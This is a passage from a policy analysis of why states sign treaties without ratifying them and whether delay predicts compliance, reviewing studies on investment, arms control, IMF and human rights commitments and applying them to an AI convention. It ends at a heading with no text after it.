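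Doubts about cheating would probably be a bigger obstacle for AI than for nuclear testing. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. A large data centre is visible and uses a lot of electricity, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it is training a banned model or serving ordinary customers. A senator who rejected the test ban because other countries might cheat would have a stronger case against an AI treaty.

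Some military objections to arms treaties apply only to weapons. An ageing AI model can be checked without setting off an explosion. A state that gave up a model could also restore it from a copy far more easily than it could rebuild a missile force, which makes giving one up less frightening but makes the promise harder to trust.

The arguments of 1926 would apply to AI with few changes. Armed forces could say that AI makes strikes more precise and wars shorter, and that less scrupulous rivals will develop it anyway. They would also have stronger commercial allies than Fries did. Nuclear tests have almost no civilian use, and poison gas was a small part of the chemical industry's business, but limits on the most capable AI systems would affect the main product of some of the world's largest companies.

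## Why do states sign treaties and then not ratify them?

The arms treaties that stalled did so for different reasons, ranging from missile defence to tear gas. Political scientists have looked for patterns across hundreds or thousands of treaties. They have good evidence that strict approval rules slow ratification, and some evidence that a shortage of legislative time does too. It is harder to tell how often governments sign without intending to ratify, because they rarely admit it.

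Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Several can apply to the same treaty, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Leaders misjudge the opposition at home | More delay where many people can block a treaty and where politics is hard to predict |
| Legislatures are short of time | Delay even for treaties with enough votes, especially when there is other business to pass |
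| Governments sign for the credit and never mean to ratify | Many signatures, but few attempts to get approval |
| Governments wait for one another | Ratifications that come in clusters, after neighbours or rivals have moved |
| Governments change their own law first | Longer delays for treaties that need new laws, then ratification soon after those laws pass |

### Bargaining abroad and at home

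*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play on two levels at once. They bargain with foreign governments, but they also need a deal that people at home will accept. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of deals that would win approval at home. A treaty can succeed only if it falls within the win-set of every country that has to ratify it.

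Suppose two governments are negotiating how much notice an AI company must give before it releases a powerful model. One country's legislature will accept up to 40 days, and the other's insists on at least 30, so any figure from 30 to 40 would pass in both. But if the first country's president wrongly believes the legislature would accept 50 days and signs a treaty that requires it, the legislature will not ratify the treaty, even though both leaders want it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from a leader's deliberate decision to break a promise.

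The size of a win-set depends partly on how many veto players there are and how much they disagree. Veto players are the people or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can change policy. A second chamber makes ratification much harder if the president's opponents control it, but only a little harder if the president's allies do.

Veto players, such as legislatures that can block ratification, cannot alone explain why so many signed treaties go unratified. A leader who knows that the legislature will reject a treaty can decline to sign it. A leader who signs a treaty that the legislature then rejects either misjudged the legislature or saw value in signing even without ratification.

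### Evidence from 2,595 investment treaties

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013) is the largest test of these ideas. It studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties are useful for research because their texts are so similar that differences in delay probably come from the countries. They also have only two parties, so states aren't waiting to see what a large group does.

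About half of the investment treaties took effect within two years of signature, but at the end of 2005 a quarter of all those signed, more than 600, were not in force. Japan had brought all 15 of its treaties into force and Hungary 56 of its 58, while more than a third of Russia's 71 were not yet in force. Brazil signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none. The longest delay in the data was for a treaty that France and Chad signed in 1960, which had still not taken effect in 2007.

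Haftel and Thompson used event history analysis, the family of methods that includes the survival curve, to estimate how each feature of a country changes the "hazard rate". Here, that is roughly the chance that a treaty still waiting will take effect in the next month. A feature that lowers this chance by 27% lengthens the wait by more than that, and by an average of 37% if the chance is the same every month.

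The table gives their main estimates. For features measured on a scale, it shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between treaties.

| Feature | Change in the monthly chance of taking effect |
|---|---|
| Harder legal requirements for ratification | −27% |
| More political constraints on the government | −8% |
| Better record of ratifying earlier investment treaties | +12% |
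| Stronger law and order | +7% |
| More democratic | +5% |
| Larger economy | +9% |
| More similar voting at the UN | +17% |
| The two countries are allies | +11% |
| At least one has a left-wing government | +32% |

The article's table lists 2% for the ratification record, but this looks like a misprint. The hazard ratios beside it work out to 12%, the figure given in the text.

Legal requirements slow ratification considerably. Haftel and Thompson scored them from zero, where a government needs no legislative approval, to three, where it needs more than a simple majority, as in the United States. Their model predicts that almost all treaties that need no legislative approval will take effect within five years, compared with only about half of those that need majorities in two chambers. These are averages, but there are exceptions. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention years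 before Britain did, despite having stricter requirements.

In *Wait 'til next year*, a dissertation on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and its related treaties, Irish (2013) similarly found that earlier research had overestimated the importance of leaders and underestimated that of legislators and formal ratification rules.

The evidence on broader political constraints is less clear. Haftel and Thompson measured these with an index of how many domestic institutions, including courts and regional governments, can block a policy change. The effect in the table is only 8% per standard deviation. But one of their graphs shows about half of treaties taking effect within five years where constraints are low, and only a quarter where they are high. A steady effect of the size in the table would lower the share from half to about 44%. Their models allow some effects to change over time,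 which may explain the difference, but the size of this effect is much less certain than its direction.

Predictability appears to help a little. If leaders avoid signing treaties they expect to fail, fewer treaties should stall in countries with open and stable politics, where both sides can foresee problems with ratification. Democracies and countries with good ratification records did bring treaties into force faster. But the effect of democracy is small, and law and order makes no significant difference in the models that include legal requirements. A good ratification record could also mean that a government faces little opposition, not that its leaders foresee which treaties will fail.

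Interviews give more direct evidence that leaders misjudge opposition. American negotiators told Haftel and Thompson that they start talks on an investment treaty only when they expect both countries to ratify it. The United States and Russia signed one in 1992, and the Senate soon approved it. The treaty then stalled in the Duma, where the oil lobby opposed letting in foreign companies. A State Department official complained of "unspecified concerns" there that were "impossible to anticipate". Almost twenty years later, Russia had still not ratified the treaty.

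### When a treaty has the votes but not the time

President Bill Clinton sent the Law of the Sea convention to the Senate in 1994. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama also listed it as a priority, and at times more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate never voted on it. Opposition from veto players does not easily explain a case like this.

Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, argue that treaties often stall because they take up valuable Senate time. A group of fewer than a third of senators cannot vote a treaty down, but it can drag out the debate. Senate leaders can cut the debate short, but that also takes time they could spend on laws that voters care about. A State Department treaty official told Kelley and Pevehouse in an interview that treaties "don't have a constituency."

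*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* tests its argument on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, which took another two years to approve it. The longest waits were 43 years with the president and 41 in the Senate. About three-quarters of the treaties were eventually ratified. An earlier draft of the article cites a count in which the United States had ratified 34 of 76 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. That was the second-lowest total in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

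Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents take longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party holds more seats in Congress, which suggests that a lack of votes is not the main obstacle. An increase of one standard deviation in the president's share of seats lengthened the predicted wait by almost 25%, or about a year. Popular presidents also took longer. The likely reason is that a president with a friendly Congress would rather use it to pass domestic laws, such as a health reform.

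This finding should not carry too much weight. In a simple comparison, presidents sent the Senate 16% of the waiting treaties each year when their party had a majority and 20% when it did not, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect is clearer in the full model, which also accounts for the type of treaty and the politics of the Senate.

The timing of elections also supports the theory. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years and 4.2 in years without a national election. Senators avoid difficult domestic laws in an election year, which leaves more time for treaties. Presidents' concern for their legacy doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the Senate approved treaties no faster in a president's last year in office than in years when the president was up for re-election.

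Treaties that required new American laws took about 40% longer to get through the Senate. Two details suggest that this delay was not due to the kind of careful legal preparation Switzerland did before it ratified the updated data protection convention. These treaties did not spend any longer with the president, the stage when officials would do much of the preparation. The extra delay in the Senate was also greater when the president's party was stronger, although a friendly Congress should make new laws easier to pass.

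Opposition also helps explain why treaties go unratified, and a shortage of time can make it more effective. A more conservative chair of the Senate's foreign relations committee lengthened the Senate stage by nearly 40%. On average, human rights treaties spent more than 15 years longer in the Senate than environmental ones.

The United States may also lose a negotiating advantage if it repeatedly fails to ratify treaties. In a two-level game, a negotiator can ask for concessions by pointing to a difficult legislature at home. This works only if other governments believe the concessions will secure ratification. According to a former State Department legal adviser quoted by Kelley and Pevehouse, they often do not believe this.

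### Signature as a signal to parliament

If lawmakers neglect some treaties because those treaties seem unimportant, a signature might help by signaling that a treaty deserves attention. In a mathematical model by Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016), domestic veto players are unsure how important an issue is. When several well-informed governments publicly sign a treaty on it, the veto players have more reason to think the issue matters and may agree to ratify.

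An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a parliament thinks there is a 30% chance that a problem is serious enough to need a treaty, and that well-informed governments would sign 90% of the time if it were and 50% of the time if it were not. One such signature should raise the parliament's estimate to 44%, and three independent ones should raise it to 71%. A signature from a government that signs every treaty should not change the estimate.

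Hugh-Jones and colleagues tested the model on 126 international environmental agreements. Treaties were more likely to be ratified when signatories included countries with a lot of general knowledge or expertise on the issue. This fits the model, but well-informed countries may also choose to sign better treaties, which others would have ratified anyway.

*Signing as Signalling in International Environmental Agreements* (Nazarova, Di Maria and Lazarova, 2024) found that signing a treaty significantly increases the probability that a country will ratify it. The study used data on 52 agreements and 203 countries from 1975 to 2017. Its finding goes against the common view that a signature is a formality.

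The signature itself may not cause ratification, because a government that already wants to join a treaty is more likely both to sign and to ratify it. In the thesis *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, Nazarova (2022) examined whether a signature matters more when it comes from the government that negotiated the treaty. A new government that signs a treaty its predecessor negotiated has at least shown that support for the treaty can survive an election.

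### Signing with little prospect of ratification

The people who recommend signing a treaty are often not the people who have to get it ratified. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, diplomats at the UN encouraged their governments to sign a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. The number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but ratification was slow in many of those countries. Elsig and Milewicz use this case in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* to introduce a theory about diplomats.

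They argue that diplomats become attached to a text they helped write and feel obliged to honour the compromises they made with colleagues. Diplomats can persuade their governments to sign, but they have little influence once the treaty reaches parliament.

Elsig and Milewicz tested this on 52 global treaties adopted between 1990 and 2005, with data on 193 states. Each additional diplomat at a country's UN mission in New York made the country 0.8% to 1.9% more likely to sign a treaty. For 13 high-profile treaties, they could also count the delegates at the negotiations, and each additional delegate made signature 1.5% to 5.3% more likely. The size of the UN mission had no significant effect on ratification. The size of the delegation had a significant effect in the simplest model, but not when they controlled for other features of the countries.

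Delegation size is an imperfect measure of attachment to a treaty, because a government may send more people to negotiations when it already cares about the subject. But that interest would probably speed up ratification too, and governments with larger delegations did not reliably ratify faster. Western democracies signed the most treaties, while the new democracies of eastern Europe ratified the most.

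Enthusiastic diplomats are not the same as governments that deliberately sign a treaty for show, although there are examples of that too:

- Brazil signed its investment treaties partly to make the debate at home more favourable to foreign investment, according to a former diplomat whom Haftel and Thompson interviewed.
- The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to show supporters that it represented their interests, and the Rome Statute to have a say in how the International Criminal Court developed, according to Elsig and Milewicz.

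Haftel and Thompson also found that investment treaties between countries with a shared colonial history were slower to take effect. They suggest that some of these treaties were symbolic, especially those between developing countries that invested little in each other.

Symbolic signing is probably easier with multilateral treaties. If a government expects other signatories not to ratify either, it can take credit for signing without much risk of blame for keeping the treaty out of force. Haftel and Thompson raise this possibility but could not test it with their data on bilateral treaties.

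It is hard to measure how often governments sign treaties they never mean to ratify, because it is difficult to distinguish them from governments that never found the time. One rough check is whether a government asks its legislature for approval. Of the 352 treaties in Kelley and Pevehouse's study, presidents had sent all but 32 (9%) to the Senate. Not all of those 32 were signed for show. As a senator, Obama urged President George W. Bush to send the Senate a convention on tobacco control, but six years into his own presidency he had still not sent it. Signing purely for show therefore looks uncommon in the United States, although a president can also send a treaty to the Senate knowing that the Senate won't act on it.

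### Waiting for other countries

Governments can have good reasons to let others ratify first. If a treaty protects something that everyone shares, such as the climate, each country benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it joins. Countries that hold out may also win concessions from those that have already ratified. Haftel and Thompson note that this has happened in climate negotiations.

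States worry that if they give up a weapon, a rival will keep it. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* argues that insecure surroundings delay or prevent ratification of treaties restricting particularly cruel weapons, and that countries are more likely to ratify when many others in their region have done so. The test ban treaty fits the first argument well, since India and Pakistan have each stayed out while watching the other.

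This explanation has less support from the large studies than the first two. A bilateral investment treaty has only two parties, so neither has a group of other states to watch, and Kelley and Pevehouse studied only the United States. Even when ratifications cluster, the countries may not be copying one another, because neighbours often have similar governments or have to meet the same EU deadline.

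### Where the studies disagree

Haftel and Thompson found that political constraints slow ratification, while Elsig and Milewicz found that they had no significant effect on either signature or ratification. Both studies used the same index of constraints, so the conflicting results are better explained by the different questions they asked. Haftel and Thompson looked only at treaties that both countries had signed, and measured how long ratification then took. Elsig and Milewicz looked at whether states joined treaties at all, across subjects including trade, crime and human rights. The disagreement does not affect the strongest result, which concerns the formal requirements for ratification, because Elsig and Milewicz did not test those requirements separately.

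The studies also disagree about common-law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's. Haftel and Thompson found that treaties involving at least one of these countries were 31% more likely to take effect in a given month. Elsig and Milewicz found these countries less likely to sign treaties and to ratify them. Both findings could be right if common-law governments sign fewer treaties but follow through on those they sign.

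The design of the treaty may matter too. *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement* (Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid, 2024) describes an argument from international law that common-law countries prefer non-binding obligations, while civil-law countries, such as France, prefer binding ones. But investment treaties are firmly binding, so this argument does not explain why common-law countries brought them into force quickly.

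Nazarova and colleagues found that signing makes ratification more likely, yet the diplomats who push for signature seem to have little effect on ratification. Both can be true, because signatories may ratify more often on average even if the extra signatures that enthusiastic diplomats obtain rarely lead to ratification.

### How well do these findings apply to AI?

Investment treaties are easier to ratify than the AI convention because they follow a standard form and companies lobby for them. Several signatories of the AI convention still need new laws to comply with it, and Haftel and Thompson expect treaties that require more change, or affect more interest groups, to take longer. Half of investment treaties took effect within two years, but that is a poor basis for predicting how many of the AI convention's signatories will ratify in that time.

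The effect of formal requirements should carry over better to AI treaties, because the same legislatures have to approve both kinds of treaty. It would matter most for a future treaty restricting the most capable AI systems, since American ratification would be essential and would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Formal requirements explain less about the slow ratification of the AI convention so far, since even Britain, where the procedure is light, has not ratified it.

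A shortage of time and attention better explains the British case, where ratification looks like a low priority. Kelley and Pevehouse studied only American treaties, but ministers everywhere have to decide what to put before parliament. An AI treaty could avoid this problem if voters cared enough about it. They would be more likely to care about a treaty on the dangers of very powerful systems than one on impact assessments and complaints procedures.

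The convention's subject may make states less likely to ratify it. In Elsig and Milewicz's data, states were 18 to 19% more likely to ratify a security treaty than one on human rights. In the United States, human rights treaties wait especially long in the Senate. Governments might therefore present the next AI treaty as a security measure, but that would not guarantee faster ratification. Elsig and Milewicz's security category includes agreements on crime and diplomatic relations, which require much smaller concessions from states than giving up a military advantage.

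Lawmakers considering AI treaties, like those considering environmental agreements, have to rely on experts to judge how serious the problem is. Under Hugh-Jones and colleagues' theory, the AI convention should have benefited from the signatures of the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, which all know a good deal about AI. But none of the four has ratified it, so their signatures are probably a weaker signal now than they were at first.

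The incentive to wait for others is fairly weak for the AI convention. Most of its benefits go to people in the countries that apply it, so Norway would lose little by ratifying before Switzerland. The incentive would be much stronger for a treaty limiting the most capable models. Each country would benefit from the others' restraint, as with climate treaties, and might fear falling behind if it went first, as with weapons treaties.

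A longer delay also makes a change of government before ratification more likely, according to an Uppsala University analysis that applies lessons from arms control to AI (2026). Presidents in Kelley and Pevehouse's study took almost two years on average just to send a treaty to the Senate, so an administration that signs one near the end of its term, as Biden's did with the AI convention, will usually leave the decision to its successor.

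## Does a long delay predict weaker compliance?

There is very little direct evidence on whether slow ratifiers later comply less than quick ones. A government that takes eight years to ratify a treaty may care little about it, or it may have spent those years preparing to comply. Political scientists have done much more research on the related question of whether treaties change what states do at all, and their disputes show that simple comparisons can easily mislead.

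It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Do states that ratify late comply less than states that ratify early?
- Does ratifying a treaty change a state's behaviour?
- Do signatories that never ratify comply anyway?

Late ratification could predict poor compliance without causing it. Early ratifiers might have the best compliance records even if a treaty changed nobody's behaviour, because states that already met its requirements had no reason to wait.

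### Early and late ratifiers

The closest to a direct test is *Ratification Delay* (2005), a conference paper on the Basel Convention, which controls international shipments of hazardous waste. It argues that the time a legislature takes to approve a treaty signals how far the country intends to comply. Using survival curves and a related statistical model, the paper finds that the delay depended on whether a country already had its own rules on the subject and how good its regulation was in general.

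These results explain the delay, but they don't show what countries did with their waste afterwards. A country with hazardous waste laws and capable regulators probably complies better than one without them. But that is an inference from the causes of delay, and it could fail if some countries ratify quickly for other reasons.

*Ties That Do Not Bind* (2007), another conference paper, gives a reason to expect this. In its mathematical model, some states sign and ratify a treaty but never write it into their own law. A government with that plan has nothing to prepare, so it could ratify at once. It might even hurry to ratify if doing so is an easy way to satisfy campaigners at home.

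Data on an older commitment, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, allow a rough check. Article VIII requires a country to let people and companies pay freely for imports and other current transactions abroad. Countries join the IMF first and can wait as long as they like before accepting Article VIII, so the wait resembles a ratification delay. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) estimated that a country had about a 25% chance of accepting within five years of joining and a 50% chance within 31 years.

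Simmons also listed the countries that broke the rule after accepting it. The four countries with the worst records between 1967 and 1997 had all accepted by 1967, which was early by IMF standards. The Dominican Republic had restrictions in all 31 years, El Salvador in 27, Jamaica in 25 and Guyana in 24. But late accepters broke the rule too, including 46 countries that had been committed for three years or less by 1997.

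This comparison is crude because the early group had to keep its promise through the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s, while many of the late group accepted shortly before the financial turmoil of 1996 and 1997. Still, it does not support the idea that quick acceptance reliably predicts good compliance.

### How ratifiers can comply more when a treaty changes nothing

Suppose 100 states sign a treaty that requires governments to test AI systems before using them. Fifty are careful, and 90% of them test their systems. The other 50 are careless, and only 20% of them test. Ratifying doesn't change either rate, so the treaty has no effect. But ratifying is easier for careful states, so more of them ratify, and most of those do so early.

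| When states ratify | Careful states | Careless states | States that test | Share that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 30 | 5 | 28 of 35 | 80% |
| Later | 10 | 5 | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Never | 10 | 40 | 17 of 50 | 34% |

Altogether, 38 of the 50 ratifiers test their systems (76%), compared with 17 of the 50 states that never ratify (34%). A researcher comparing the two groups might credit the treaty with an improvement of 42 percentage points, when its true effect is zero. The difference is a selection effect, because states already inclined to comply are more likely to ratify.

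Selection biases an estimate of the treaty's effect, but it can help with forecasting. In the example, late ratifiers test less often than early ones, so an observer who knew nothing else about a state could use its delay to help predict how often it tests.

A long delay predicts weaker compliance only if careless states are the ones that ratify late. Suppose instead that most of the careful states spend years changing their laws first, so that 10 of them ratify within two years and 30 ratify later. The compliance rate is then 67% among early ratifiers and 80% among late ones, so a long delay predicts stronger compliance, even though only the reason for waiting has changed.

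### Easy treaties have good records

Selection also affects which treaties states write. By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states generally comply with their treaties, with little need for punishment. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and that help and persuasion work better than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compared states to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsal time and switch to easier music. The orchestras make no more mistakes than before, but this doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states may comply without enforcement because they mostly choose treaties that require little of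 them.

They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries whose tariffs would otherwise be 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its promise. The treaty can last only if a cheater loses at least as much from punishment as it gains by cheating. In their model, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation isn't enough if the treaty cuts them by more than about 37%.

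The historical evidence fits this fairly well. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified, according to Downs and colleagues, so high compliance was unsurprising. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more than most arms agreements, and several navies broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

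The agreements that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain because they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been closer than they looked to what states would have done without the agreements. That may be right, but critics could use the same reply to dismiss almost any demanding treaty that states observed.

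The AI convention is shallow by this standard, because parties can count their existing laws toward compliance and choose many of their own measures. If Downs and colleagues are right, most parties will comply whether they ratify in two years or ten, so a long delay would predict little difference in compliance.

### Did accepting Article VIII change anything?

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the selection of states that join it concerns Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement. The IMF rarely punishes members that violate it, and a country cannot formally take back its acceptance. Simmons argued that governments comply mainly to protect their reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business elsewhere.

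The data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Some governments that had accepted were much more likely to comply than others. In Simmons's analysis of 1982 to 1995, a large increase in restrictions elsewhere in a country's region raised its predicted chance of breaking the rule by 62 percentage points, while a similarly large improvement in the rule of law reduced it by 45. Democracy made no clear difference. A country's courts and neighbours are probably better predictors of its compliance than the date on which it accepted.

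von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and found that governments changed their behaviour before they accepted the obligation. Over roughly the last four years before acceptance, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After controlling for economic conditions, their behaviour in those years was indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted. This is partly the IMF's doing. Its staff first press a country to remove its restrictions and usually suggest accepting Article VIII only once it has done so.

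Ordinary statistical controls cannot fully solve this problem, because some of the causes are hard to measure. A new finance minister who believes in free markets might both lift restrictions and accept Article VIII. The minister's beliefs would then explain the compliance, but a researcher who could not observe them would credit the treaty.

The model that von Stein built to deal with this has one equation for whether a country accepts, and separate equations for whether countries impose restrictions with and without having accepted. In simplified form:

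- A country accepts if *a* + *u* is greater than zero.
- A country imposes restrictions if *b* + *e* is greater than zero.

Here *a* and *b* are the combined effects of everything the researcher can measure, while *u* and *e* are the effects of everything else. The minister's beliefs would raise *u* and lower *e*. If many countries have hidden influences like this, *u* and *e* will be negatively correlated, and an ordinary model will overestimate the effect of acceptance. The estimated correlation was −0.53 for countries that had accepted.

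Once the model accounted for this, acceptance reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on. On this view, Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying for it takes enough effort to keep out most governments that would later break the rule.

### The reply to von Stein

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that Article VIII screens countries but argued that it can still affect their behaviour. A government may fully intend to comply when it accepts the article and then face a crisis it did not expect. Because it has staked its reputation, it should try harder to avoid restrictions than a similar government that never made the promise.

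They also found a technical fault in the new model. One variable marks the years after a country accepted, so it predicts acceptance perfectly in those years. This kind of model has no valid solution when it includes such a variable. For more than 1,200 observations, the estimated chance of acceptance was above 99.9999%.

Selection explained less than half of the fall in the estimate. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the model with the hidden correlations set to zero, which turns off the correction for unmeasured causes, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14, still far below the original 27. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the time since a country last had restrictions.

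Their own method, matching, compares each country that accepted with a similar one that did not. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 acceptances. The paired countries had restrictions equally often over the previous four years and had similar economies and trade policies. In the year after acceptance, countries that accepted were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches.

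That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure political will through signs such as openness to foreign capital, but a new minister's beliefs might not affect those signs for several years.

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) revisited the dispute using a model that allows for hidden causes with weaker assumptions about their distribution. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Among countries that had accepted, acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points on average, and the effect lasted for a decade. The model predicted that acceptance would reduce the chance by more than 10 points among countries that had not accepted. They took this as evidence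 of screening, because those countries would have had to change more.

| Analysis | Method | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | No adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Correction for hidden causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching similar countries | 24 points in the year after acceptance |
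| Braumoeller and colleagues | More flexible correction for hidden causes | 6 points, lasting about a decade |

The estimates measure slightly different things, but they all use much the same data, and they vary too widely to trust any one of them closely. Acceptance probably had some effect, but at least half of the simple difference between the two groups, and perhaps nearly all of it, came from which countries accepted rather than from acceptance itself.

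Warren and co-authors found that after a country accepts this kind of financial commitment, shifts to the left or right in its executive also affect whether it complies. Quick ratification may show that the government of the day is keen, but it is much weaker evidence about the government that will be in office ten years later.

### Human rights treaties

Article VIII is unusual because businesses quickly notice when a country stops letting them make or receive payments. Human rights treaties are a closer match for the AI convention, because they mainly protect people from their own governments and other countries lose little when a party breaks them.

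In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway published *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, a study of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over almost forty years. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that had not. After controlling for other differences, however, Hathaway found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and that several seemed to be associated with worse ones.

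Ratification does not necessarily make governments more abusive. Governments accused of abuses may ratify a treaty to reduce the pressure on them, which would be selection in the opposite direction from Article VIII. Hathaway suggested that ratification can also relieve pressure for real change, because governments get credit for their promises and few people check whether they keep them.

Some of the result may come from the way researchers measured abuse. Ratings of torture often rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the U.S. State Department, whose standards have become stricter. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss adjusted for this change and found that ratifying the UN torture convention was associated with better treatment of people, whereas the unadjusted ratings had suggested the opposite.

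Simmons's 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* argued that treaties work mainly through people inside a country. Ratification can put a subject on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers an argument to use in court and encourage campaigners. The book found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. Stable democracies had less to improve, and in harsh dictatorships people had little chance of using the treaty against their government.

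Simmons used instrumental variables to deal with selection. These are factors that affect whether a country ratifies but should not otherwise affect how it treats people. A demanding approval procedure might qualify. If a country is slow only because its constitution requires a two-thirds vote, its delay should barely help predict how it will behave afterwards.

Yonatan Lupu took another approach in a 2013 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, using countries' records of joining many different treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, then comparing countries that were about equally willing. The convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights. The torture convention and the main treaty on civil and political rights had no significant effect on the abuses Lupu examined.

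These studies mostly test whether ratification changes behaviour, and they do not settle whether late ratifiers comply less. They do suggest that a late ratifier with independent courts and active campaign groups may well comply better than an early one where nobody can bring a case.

### Policy changes before ratification

If a government changes its policy in order to ratify, a study that measures compliance only from ratification onward will miss the change. Baccini and Urpelainen (2014), in *Before Ratification*, found such changes in developing countries that signed trade agreements with rich countries. The developing countries adopted emission standards for cars after signing but before ratifying.

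They explain this by the need to get the agreement through the other country's political system. A developing country that expects to gain from a trade agreement can improve its chances by adopting policies that benefit influential groups in the richer country. For example, car makers that already meet strict standards at home might welcome the same standards abroad. The pressure to adopt such policies is strongest while ratification is still in doubt.

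Measuring from too late a date can cause a large error. Suppose 20% of countries have a policy when they sign a treaty, 60% have it when they ratify and 65% have it five years later. A researcher who measures only from ratification would find an increase of 5 percentage points instead of the 45-point increase since signature.

But the treaty may not have caused all 45 points either, which was also part of the dispute over Article VIII. Simmons and Hopkins argued that if governments lifted restrictions to prepare for acceptance, researchers should count that as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein gave several reasons to doubt this. Behaviour got somewhat worse after the year of acceptance, which would be surprising if governments were trying to protect a new reputation. Countries that eventually accepted had also been less restrictive than the rest long before they were close to accepting.

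If a country changes its law before ratifying the AI convention, a study of the years after ratification may find no change, whether or not the convention prompted the law. Switzerland is drafting a law so that it can ratify. If it passes the law in 2030 and ratifies the following year, such a study would miss the convention's effect. The EU adopted its AI Act before it signed the convention and for its own reasons, so a finding that ratification changed nothing there would be broadly correct.

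The mechanism Baccini and Urpelainen describe is probably weak for the AI convention, since its signatories have little reason to wait for one another. It could be stronger for a treaty between the United States and China, where each country might have to show restraint before the other's leaders would agree to ratify.

### SALT II: compliance without ratification

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Both countries nevertheless kept to most of its limits for several years.

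President Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 the navy retired a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over one of the treaty's limits. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, partly by testing a second new type of land-based missile when the text allowed only one.

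In May 1986 Reagan announced that the limits in SALT II, which the United States had signed but never ratified, would no longer guide American decisions. That November the air force equipped another bomber with cruise missiles, which took the United States past one of the treaty's ceilings. Reagan needed no vote or notice period, because observing the limits had been a policy that the president could change. Ratification might not have preserved the limits much longer, though, since the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985.

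SALT II shows that rivals can comply with an unratified treaty for years, but much of it was easy to comply with. According to Downs and colleagues, it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40% between signature and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides already planned to build.

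Compliance was weaker with the harder part of the treaty. SALT II required each side to have no more than 2,250 missile launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 when it signed and never made the required reduction. The two governments mostly avoided going further than the treaty allowed, but without ratification the Soviet Union did not give up weapons it already had.

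Both governments also kept to the arrangement because each could see roughly what the other was deploying and could respond in kind. Signatories of the AI convention have no similar reason to comply. If Britain failed to protect people in Britain, for example, Norway would gain nothing by withholding rights from Norwegians.

### What would a slow AI signatory's delay justify believing?

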